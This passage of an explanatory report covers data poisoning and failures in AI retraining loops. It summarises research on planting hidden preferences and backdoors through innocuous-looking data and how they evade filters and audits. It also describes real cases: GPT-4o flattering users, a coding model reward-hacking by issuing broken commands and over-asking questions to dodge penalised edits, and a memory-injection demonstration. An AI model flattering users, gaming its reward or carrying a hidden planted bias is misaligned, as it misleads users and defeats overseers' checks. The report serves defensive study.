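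Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that shared starting weights were necessary, because the trait didn't pass between separately initialised models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found that the two models need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether the effect requires a particular type of optimiser, so changing the optimiser is not a dependable defence.

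Retraining loops often meet even the stricter original condition, because many logged replies come from a slightly older version of the model being trained. For example, if a business customer instructs a chatbot to favour its products, the preference might leave traces in the chatbot's replies on other topics. These experiments did not test this on production logs.

### Phantom Transfer

Few companies train chatbots on lists of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, first released in February 2026) showed that a similar effect works with ordinary instructions and answers. Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday requests, while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teachers had to be brief, which left little room for obvious favouritism,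 and the researchers removed any answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or the name of the author of *Jane Eyre*, looked innocuous.

They trained four student models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite president, religion, country or historical leader. Students trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time. Those trained on Gemma's poisoned answers named it 51% of the time on average, and those trained on GPT-4.1's named it 37% of the time. The attack failed when Stalin was the target and GPT-4.1 was the teacher, possibly because GPT-4.1 would not take on the assigned role.

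Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, including a control that removes 10% of the data at random. They tested six of the 11 on all four students, using Gemma's answers. The table shows the average over every combination of student and target.

| Defence | Target named |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean version of the data for comparison | 53% |
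| Model judge looking for anything suspicious | 53% |
| Model judge told the target and the method | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Random removal raised the average by five points, so differences of that size mean little. The two kinds of filter flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. With paraphrasing, the average was about a third lower than with random removal, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for Reagan fell from 76% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call this reduction marginal, which understates it. But 24% is still far above the rate for clean data, and paraphrasing would take a lot of work for a partial defence.

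The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them converted each prompt and answer into a list of numbers and looked for clusters or outliers. After these filters, the student still named the target 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on known poisoned examples for all four targets, which is more than a real defender would have. It reduced the rate to 0% for Stalin but left it at 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

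That classifier was not very good. It had to choose between clean data and the four targets, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the paper gives its accuracy as about 30% in one place and 40% in another. It recognised the Stalin data best, but the attack failed for that target. These results suggest that the poisoned answers contain differences a better classifier might find. The paper's claim that nobody can filter out the poison, even knowing how it got there, therefore goes further than its evidence. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't test human reviewers.

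In a variation that planted a backdoor, half of the 50,000 training examples paired prompts that showed faint enthusiasm for Reagan with answers that showed faint enthusiasm for Catholicism. Student models trained on the dataset favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and the backdoor survived both filtering by the fully informed judge and paraphrasing.

### Could ordinary accounts do this?

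Despite these results, defenders can reasonably argue that filters are worth using because they need few resources and remove crude poison and accidental contamination. They can also argue that an attack requiring control of much of a dataset is unlikely to come through ordinary accounts.

In the paper's own tests, the general-purpose word filter and judge each caught every example of a conventional backdoor that used an odd cue word, though the judge also flagged 6% of the other examples. A judge given a description of the attack caught all the poison in four more datasets. Two of these hid the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking text, and the judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples from each without removing any of the 1,035 clean ones. Dropping such filters because Phantom Transfer evades them would let much simpler attacks through.

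The figures mostly support the second part too. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. With Souly and colleagues' backdoors, it depended on the number instead. Matching that 40% share in a million-event training set would take 400,000 events. With a cap of two events per account, the attacker would need 200,000 accounts, which would cost about $52,000 to verify by phone at the US price given earlier. A government could afford that, but so many accounts would be hard to hide. The attacker would also need some way to get the hidden preference into the chatbot's replies, which account holders don't write.

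An attacker also cannot be sure the preference will take hold. Draganov and colleagues also made datasets of 10,000 examples favouring each of 30 public figures. On the largest model tested, with 27 billion weights, the rate of naming the target rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong but by less than 10 points for 19 of the 30. The attack tended to work better on larger models, so results from small ones may understate the risk.

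The reply is much less convincing for suppliers. A contractor who uses a language model to write a fine-tuning dataset controls all of it, and so does anyone who has tampered with the contractor's model. In one test, 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts were enough to make a student model name Catholicism more than half the time. Mixing in clean data from elsewhere should weaken the effect, but the team needs enough of it from sources it can trust. A cap on the share of training data from any one supplier or model would address this better than a cap on accounts.

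An insider could poison training data without writing any new events. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes a related method, logit-linear selection, that passes on a bias by choosing particular pairs from an existing preference dataset. If an insider chose logged events this way, each one would be genuine, so a filter that judges events one at a time would find nothing wrong. The rules that select events from the log therefore need as much protection as the events themselves.

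### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should record where their data comes from, look for patterns across whole datasets and audit the model after training. An audit can examine only the model's answers (black-box) or also its weights and activations, the numbers it computes while processing text (white-box). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also treat data audits and model audits as complementary, alongside secure infrastructure and monitoring of the model in use.

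Ordinary release tests might catch some of these models by accident. GPT-4.1 scored 50% to 64% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma's poisoned answers, and 70% after training on Gemma's clean answers. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 23% to 36% after the poisoned answers and 56% after the clean ones. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, though, general-knowledge scores stayed level. And when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the poisoned versions of GPT-4.1 scored 71% to 81%, compared with 77% for the clean one, so a developer can't rely on a drop in test scores to reveal poisoning.

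Deliberate audits had mixed results. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a third judges the conversation, gave the students that favoured Reagan nearly the same scores as a clean model. Asking a student about its loyalties and its favourite thing worked better. GPT-5 read the answers and judged whether something was wrong and, if so, what. The table shows how often it flagged a problem and how often it identified the kind of attack.

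| Model | Favours Reagan: alarm | Favours Reagan: identified | Backdoor: alarm | Backdoor: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The judge raised an alarm in every case involving a backdoored model, but it also raised one in 30% of its evaluations of the clean model. At that rate, a team releasing a clean model every week would have about 16 false alarms a year, and a team releasing one every five hours would have more than one a day. The only clean model in the comparison was a version of Gemma-3, so the false-alarm rates for the other three models are unknown. The auditor never identified the attack by asking the backdoored models direct questions. By writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model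 continue, the auditor identified the attack in 10% of evaluations of Gemma-3 and in none of OLMo-2.

Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias fairly easy to find with standard evaluations, which seems hard to reconcile with Petri's scores. Detection depends largely on whether the auditor asks about the right subject. The researchers measured the attack by asking students to name their favourite president, and an auditor who asked the same question would have found it at once. A retraining team could ask the old and new versions thousands of such questions on many subjects and look for sudden changes in the answers. This would need few resources and would probably catch a broad preference, but not one that depends on an unknown cue.

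Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with hidden behaviours planted to test auditors, and built an AI investigator to look for them. The investigator's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target model. Success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been planted. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made auditing harder still. A log of prompts and replies is more like demonstrations than synthetic documents, so a retraining team should probably expect planted behaviours to be harder to find.

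*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports the best recent result. Its method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. These were selected from 13 because they showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The result therefore applies to strong, clear behaviours. Even for those, seven successes out of seven are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%.

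White-box audits may suit retraining loops particularly well, because the team always has the previous version of the model for comparison. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, though they didn't try this on their own poisoned models. *Subliminal Steering* biased a teacher model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, then largely recovered those numbers from the teacher's apparently unrelated output. A team might use a similar method to estimate what a suspicious batch would teach before training the real model on it. It is unclear whether this would work on Phantom Transfer, because when Draganov and colleagues created a bias in that way, students mostly failed to pick it up, even from text that openly praised the target.

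## What happened in deployed retraining loops

Companies that retrain models on data from real users rarely publish much about what goes wrong. OpenAI and Cursor have published more than most, and the failures they describe did not involve an attacker. Reports of deliberate attacks on deployed systems are older and leave out most of what a defender would want to know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

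OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Each one combined many small changes to training that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, combined the ratings reward described earlier with changes to memory and the use of recent data.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry 10% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

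Accounts differ on how much of the harm came from ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer post-mortem in May more cautiously suggested that each change may have contributed, and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of the three accounts compares the released model with one trained the same way but without the ratings. The ratings very likely contributed, but how much is unknown.

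The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests. Staff made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In its own, milder account, OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed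 one in 2022. OpenAI gave HH's good numbers more weight than the sense that something was off.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change reduced much of the harm without altering the model's weights. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

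The earlier version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it wanted to keep that update's gains in maths, science and coding.

### What an inspection might have found

A search for malicious events would probably have found nothing useful in the April ratings. People pressed thumbs-up because they liked the replies, so there was no repeated text or hidden cue. A waiting period would not have helped either, because nobody would have had a reason to ban their accounts during it. A reviewer who checked whether each rating was genuine would have approved nearly all of them.

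Reviewers who looked for flattery in the replies might have learned more. Suppose 20% of unrated replies are flattering, compared with 30% of replies that got a thumbs-up. Random samples of 500 from each group would contain about 100 and 150 flattering replies, a gap more than three times its standard error. At two minutes per reply, the review would take about 33 hours. It would show that the ratings reward flattery, which people at OpenAI probably suspected already, since they had discussed the risk. Reviewers still couldn't tell how much more flattering the trained model would become, because that depends on the weight given to the ratings and on the other changes to the model.

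The reviewers could have used their time better by comparing the old and new models directly. They could have read both models' replies to 200 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the more flattering reply in each pair. If the models were equally flattering, reviewers would pick the new one's reply about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about seven. A result of 130 would be strong evidence that the new model was more flattering, whether the cause was ratings, memory or both. The prompts would need to include realistic user histories, or the comparison would miss any effect of memory.

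The wording of the question matters because if OpenAI had asked the reviewers which reply was *better*, they might well have chosen the flattering one, as the users in its A/B tests did.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI's updates came months apart, but the loop that Cursor described in March 2026 for Composer, its coding model, takes about five hours. The editor records how programmers respond to the current version, and the pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, then tests the new version. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it and starts again.

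A person reading at a typical English reading speed would need roughly 50,000 hours to read one billion tokens, and longer if the tokens were code. People can therefore inspect only a tiny sample of each cycle's data, and the sample has to be ready almost as soon as the data is.

Jackson and colleagues report three improvements to Composer 1.5 in A/B tests: edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins, numbers of users or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much a programmer would notice. The loop trains on how users respond, so the first two measures are close to what it rewards. Gains on them are good evidence that training worked as intended but weaker evidence that nothing else got worse.

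Two things got worse, both through reward hacking. One was that Composer learned to issue invalid tool commands because the pipeline discarded those attempts.

Training can encourage behaviour that never appears in the training data. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is then −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, the options that aren't penalised become more likely. If the model makes a valid attempt with probability *p* and otherwise issues a broken command, the average push towards valid attempts is proportional to −0.6*p*(1 − *p*). On an easy task with an 80% success rate, the average reward is +0.6, so training makes valid attempts more likely. The model therefore learns to issue broken commands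 only on tasks where a valid attempt would probably fail.

Under Cursor's fix, broken commands also earn −1, and the push on the hard task becomes +0.4*p*(1 − *p*). An attempt with even a poor chance of success now has a higher expected reward than a broken command.

A filter against poisoned data could create the same problem in any loop that learns this way. If the model's worst replies tend to produce conversations that the filter discards, the model never gets a penalty for them. Copying Cursor's fix by counting every discarded conversation as a failure would be risky. A program can reliably check whether a command is valid, and only the model is responsible for the command, but a user can make a conversation look suspicious on purpose. An attacker could therefore punish good replies by getting their conversations flagged. It would be safer to track which kinds of reply the filter removes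 most often and watch whether they become more common.

The other reward hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward was based on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

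### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live loop, because the model can exploit every step between the user's action and the reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, whereas in live use it annoys programmers who have work to do, and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

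That condition failed in the GPT-4o case. At least by the measures OpenAI was using, users wanted the flattering model, so their ratings and daily visits made the problem look like an improvement. Other users objected within a couple of days, including one who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. But the complaints became loud only after the full release, and they came from people writing about the problem, which the positive A/B results had not revealed.

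Even Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. Its engineers caught the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate. The reward had not corrected the behaviour and was encouraging it.

I think the argument works best where a fault causes the user trouble immediately and the user's reaction reaches the reward. A broken command usually meets both conditions, and Composer normally gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Flattery is pleasant at first, and any harm comes later. Harm from code can also be delayed. A programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing that it lacks a security check, and the loop would count that edit as a success. Insecure code was also one of the easier things to teach through poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

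Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but would cover the finished result, which might expose some faults that don't show in a single edit. None of this helps against a malicious user, who isn't trying to get work done and will accept bad code. They don't discuss such users in their description of the loop.

### A habit that outlived its cause

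OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious failure that was surprisingly hard to trace. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

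The second investigation found that the habit was concentrated in conversations with users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. These conversations accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in all other conversations. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

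The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI attributes this partly to the habit spreading within the model and partly to developers reusing the model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

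This case involved no user ratings or poisoned events, but a preference planted by an attacker could spread through reused replies in the same way, and removing the original events wouldn't remove those replies. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering mentions of frogs needed care because most of them were legitimate. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding agent.

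A uniform random sample of ChatGPT's replies would have been a poor way to find the source. Sampling each personality separately and counting mentions of goblins would have revealed the difference quickly.

### Release gates

These failures got past different parts of the release gate, which helps to explain why a team needs several kinds of check.

With fixed regression tests, a team checks every new version on the same questions and blocks the release if the answers get worse. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a classifier must handle correctly before launch. For coding, the Cursor research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter, so the model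 has to work out what the engineer meant. The tests also measure code quality, efficiency and how the model interacts with the programmer. Because the tasks come from Cursor's staff, customers who can write to the training log can't easily influence the test.

A regression test covers only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's tests didn't cover sycophancy, and no score fell when the goblin references appeared. Small losses can also add up if each version is compared only with the last. Suppose a team treats a drop of up to 0.2 points per version as noise. With a release every five hours, the model could lose almost 29 points over 144 releases in 30 days without failing the test. Comparing each version with a fixed model from several months ago, as well as with its predecessor, would prevent this.

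In a shadow run, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new model processes live traffic alongside the old one, but users see only the old model's output. This works very well for a spam filter. If the two filters disagree on 400 of 100,000 emails, reviewers can read all 400, and a cluster from one sender would stand out. The team can also backtest the new filter by running both filters on stored traffic.

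Shadow runs are harder to use with chatbots, because two replies to the same prompt nearly always differ and someone has to decide which differences matter. A shadow run of HH would have revealed the flattery only if the judge had been checking for it. With a coding agent, the hidden model can't safely run its commands on the programmer's real files, so the team has to copy the whole working environment. Shadow runs also can't show how users would react.

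Releasing a model to a small share of users first limits how many people a bad version can harm, but at ChatGPT's size even 1% of weekly users would have been about five million people. The larger weakness in April was that OpenAI had partly trained the model on ratings and then used ratings, preferences and usage to judge it in A/B tests. A limited release should include at least one measure that training doesn't reward, such as written complaints, expert judgments or the number of edits that programmers reverse a month later. Cursor compares models using both live and offline measurements, which helps only to the extent that the two can give different results. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, though they may not resemble ordinary users.

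People can catch a problem before anyone has a test for it, but only if their objections can stop the release. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or qualitative and A/B results looked good. That change is sensible, but letting any uneasy tester stop a release would also block many good ones. An objection could instead trigger a short delay and a specific test. Comparing 200 pairs of replies at four minutes a pair would take about 13 hours, which is little compared with the months between GPT-4o updates.

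It is a lot compared with Cursor's five hours. A team on that schedule can't have people test every version. It could have experts try one version a day and limit the versions in between to a small share of users, but the model would then improve more slowly for everyone else. A fast loop has to rely more on automated monitoring. For example, during Composer 2's training, the Cursor team noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes relying only on the terminal, and added rewards to discourage these habits.

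### Rolling back

A rollback is useful only if the team notices the problem and has a good version to return to. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to make its first correction, and another day to restore the old model, GG. Faster detection would have saved more time than a faster rollback. The return to GG also shows why a team should run its new tests on the old version before restoring it. With those results, OpenAI might still have chosen GG as the better of the two models, but it could have added further corrections at once.

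If a model is retrained every five hours, a fault that takes two days to notice will be in about ten versions. If the team has saved them all, it can find the first faulty one in about four tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeating. This assumes that the fault appeared once and stayed. A gradual decline has no clear starting point, so the team has to decide how much of it to undo.

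The log will also still contain two days of events from the faulty versions, so the team needs a record of which version produced each reply and should exclude the affected replies until it understands the cause. Changing the system prompt is quicker than any of this and was OpenAI's first response to the flattery. But it doesn't change the weights, and the behaviour may return when a developer uses the model with different instructions.

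### False "not spam" reports against Gmail

The best evidence of deliberate attacks on a deployed loop comes from Gmail. According to Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four such large-scale campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers tried to corrupt the labels, whereas the dictionary attack described earlier used emails that were correctly labelled as spam.

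Google observed the reports directly but inferred that the senders meant to retrain the filter. The inference is fairly safe because honest users have little reason to mark spam as legitimate in bulk. Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts and doesn't say whether any of the reports entered a training set, whether the filter's weights changed or whether more spam got through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system and other techniques, so an attack could have shifted one classifier without changing what reached inboxes.

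His recommendations include that a team can refine the contributor cap by giving each further report from an account less weight, instead of ignoring everything after the first few. If an account's *n*th report counts for 1/*n*, a thousand reports from that account count for about as much as 7.5 full-weight reports. This preserves some of the information in very active honest users' later reports, but an attacker with a thousand accounts still gets the full weight of a thousand first reports.

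Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google saw many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished. A team that bans every account favoured by a suspicious batch could therefore punish innocent users, as some attackers intend.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist and abusive messages. People often cite Tay as the classic case of data poisoning, and *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research non-profit MITRE, lists it as one. According to *ATLAS*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group skewed that data with a "repeat after me" command that made Tay repeat whatever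 they typed.

Tay made offensive posts, and Microsoft confirmed a coordinated attack, but how the attack worked is much less clear. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, apologised for a "critical oversight" but didn't explain the method, PCWorld reported at the time. Many people believed that Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

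Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning. MITRE adds that Tay later used such language unprompted with innocent users, which suggests that something carried over between conversations, but a shared store of phrases could produce this without any change to the model's weights. According to Tay's website, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*, Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so the experience could be more personal. That could describe either retraining or a system that saved information about each user.

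It is unclear from public evidence whether Microsoft retrained Tay during those 24 hours. If the posts came from the repeat command and a store of phrases, inspecting training data would have caught nothing. Microsoft would have needed to disable the command and check what went into the store. Tay is a good example of the danger of letting strangers change a public system unchecked, but it is weak evidence about poisoned weights.

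### VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files and see how many antivirus products flag them. Security companies also use its files and labels to train their detectors, so one uploader can add training data to models at several companies.

ATLAS describes a 2020 case in which researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to the platform in a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, the timestamp recorded when a program is built. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to produce mutated copies of one file. Many of the copies wouldn't run, yet several antivirus vendors labelled them as ransomware.

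MITRE also states that the copies poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify this ransomware. The entry gives no references and doesn't name a model retrained on the files. The vendors' labels aren't evidence of retraining either, since an existing detector can wrongly flag a broken copy of a file it already detects. The uploader's purpose is also unknown. It might have been poisoning, but someone testing which metame copies escaped detection would have left similar evidence. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another vulnerability database, repeats the description almost word for word and classifies it as an ATLAS case study, so it adds no independent support.

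Later research makes the attack more plausible. In experiments published in 2026, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues put tiny malicious patterns into harmless Android programs, which led antivirus products to label them as malware. Detectors trained on those labels then learned from poisoned data. This shows that shared labels can carry an attack, but not that anyone carried one out in 2020. The files in the McAfee case would have been fairly easy to hold back, because a similarity check or a search for identical compile times would have grouped them. An attacker who knew about such checks could make the files less similar and vary their compile times.

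### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent catalogues list many attacks on AI systems but contain little about retraining. None of the 26 highest-numbered cases in the July 2026 version of ATLAS, nearly all from 2025 or 2026, involves poisoned data in a retraining loop. MITRE classifies seven of these cases as incidents and 19 as exercises, in which researchers demonstrated the attack themselves.

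In several of the cases, the attack had a lasting effect without changing the model's weights. Researchers at the security company Radware used a malicious email to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they affected later conversations. In another demonstration, researchers hid a backdoor in the template that formats text for a model. Controls on training data would not have stopped either attack.

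Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send Claude 16 million queries and train their own models on the answers. The companies wanted to copy Claude rather than poison it, but the number of accounts they used is useful for judging contributor caps. With a cap of two events per account, 24,000 accounts could place 48,000 events in one training run, 192 times the 250 used in earlier examples. Few attackers have those resources, and Anthropic detected the campaigns, but a developer can't assume an attack is impractical just because it needs thousands of accounts.

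The public record for these two years therefore includes well-documented accidents at OpenAI and Cursor but, in ATLAS's recent cases, no confirmed poisoning of a deployed loop. This doesn't show that attacks are rare, because calculating a rate requires counts of both the attacks and the systems or training runs exposed to them, and nobody publishes either. Interpreting the number of known cases would also require knowing how many attacks were attempted.

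The catalogues aren't designed to supply those counts. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says its case studies come from real attacks and realistic exercises and are meant to inform organisations about threats. That purpose justifies including an instructive demonstration and leaving out a spam campaign that resembles several already listed. Adding up entries across databases would also count some events twice, as with VirusTotal, and the total would depend on whether cases like Tay belong in it.

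The record is also biased toward attacks that are easy to detect. Gmail's attackers sent so many reports that Google could see them, and the VirusTotal files shared a timestamp. A company that looks more carefully will find more attacks and so appear less secure than one that doesn't look, and neither has to publish what it finds. A successful attack may also be mistaken for an ordinary quirk of the model. OpenAI first noticed the goblins after GPT-5.1 and hadn't found their cause when it began training GPT-5.5, even though the word "goblin" was easy to search for and nobody was trying to hide it.

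## Guidance and industry practice on untrusted data

OpenAI needed two investigations to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward and some reused replies. A complete record of where each training example came from would probably have shortened the search. Government agencies and standards bodies recommend keeping such records, along with rules about who may add data, start a training run or release a model. Most of these controls don't involve inspecting the data's contents, so they stop different attacks than inspection and filtering do.

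### What each control proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one. Suppose a team freezes a batch of a million production events on Monday, stores its hash and trains on Friday. If the batch's hash on Friday matches the stored one, nobody has changed the batch. This works only if an intruder who can change the batch can't also replace the stored hash.

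A digital signature solves part of that problem. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder approved that exact version. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends signing the datasets used for training, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version.

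Neither check shows that the data is free of poisoned records. If a batch contains 250 poisoned ratings when the team signs it, the signature will still be valid. Signing protects against later changes, such as an engineer slipping events into a batch that reviewers have approved. The team should therefore sign the batch as soon as it is complete and again after inspection, so that the training program can reject any batch without the second signature.

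Provenance records cover the period before the first signature. For a chatbot event, a useful record would include the account ID or a substitute for it, the time of collection, the version of the model that replied, the source of any pasted text, and every filter or conversion rule applied since. Banerjee and Aarne add that the record of a machine-written example should identify the model that generated it, because the hidden traits described earlier transfer most easily when a model trains on its own output.

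NSA recommends keeping provenance in an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Altering an old entry would then change every later hash, and anyone with a recent copy would notice. Users may ask a company to delete their data, which is hard to do if the ledger holds the events themselves, so the team can keep events in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the ledger.

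Records of the data need little storage, about a gigabyte for a million events, assuming a kilobyte per record. Recording how training changed the weights needs much more. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy after each of 1,000 training steps would require about 16 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect full records of this kind to create major storage bottlenecks.

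The NSA advises using only authoritative sources as far as possible. This is practical for a company that buys its data but hard for the developer of a public chatbot, whose data comes mainly from users. The developer could approve narrower categories, such as events without pasted text, but could not then retrain on the rest. Approving a source also does not protect against an intruder altering it later.

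New data can go into quarantine, a storage area that the training program can't read. *Development-time threats*, from the security non-profit OWASP, suggests separate areas for data from outside suppliers, data collected in operation, data processing and training. If data can enter the training area only through the checks, no event can skip them, but a poisoned event that passes still enters the training area.

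OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to feedback datasets and reward functions. Someone who steals a data engineer's password could then add poisoned events but couldn't start a retraining run or release the resulting model. The same principle applies to programs. The program that logs ratings needs permission to add events, but not to edit old ones or read the release tests. Colluding employees could get around these limits, and so could one employee whose harmful change looks reasonable to the reviewer.

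Versioned datasets, described earlier, let a team find every model trained on a batch that later turns out to be poisoned, but they don't prevent poisoning by themselves.

Attackers can also target the checks themselves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples that the filters should catch. If a filter suddenly stops catching them, someone may have tampered with it. The team would need a separate list of these samples so that, before training starts, it can remove any that the filters missed.

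They also recommend requiring approval from several people before anyone changes a dataset or releases a model. This is reasonable for a model updated every few months. But a loop that runs every five hours produces 144 versions in 30 days, and two people spending 15 minutes each on every version would need 72 hours in total. They would probably stop reading the requests carefully long before the end. On that schedule, it makes more sense for people to approve the data sources, contributor caps, reward rules and release tests, and to let the pipeline run until someone changes one of these or a test fails.

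### Pages that change after someone lists them

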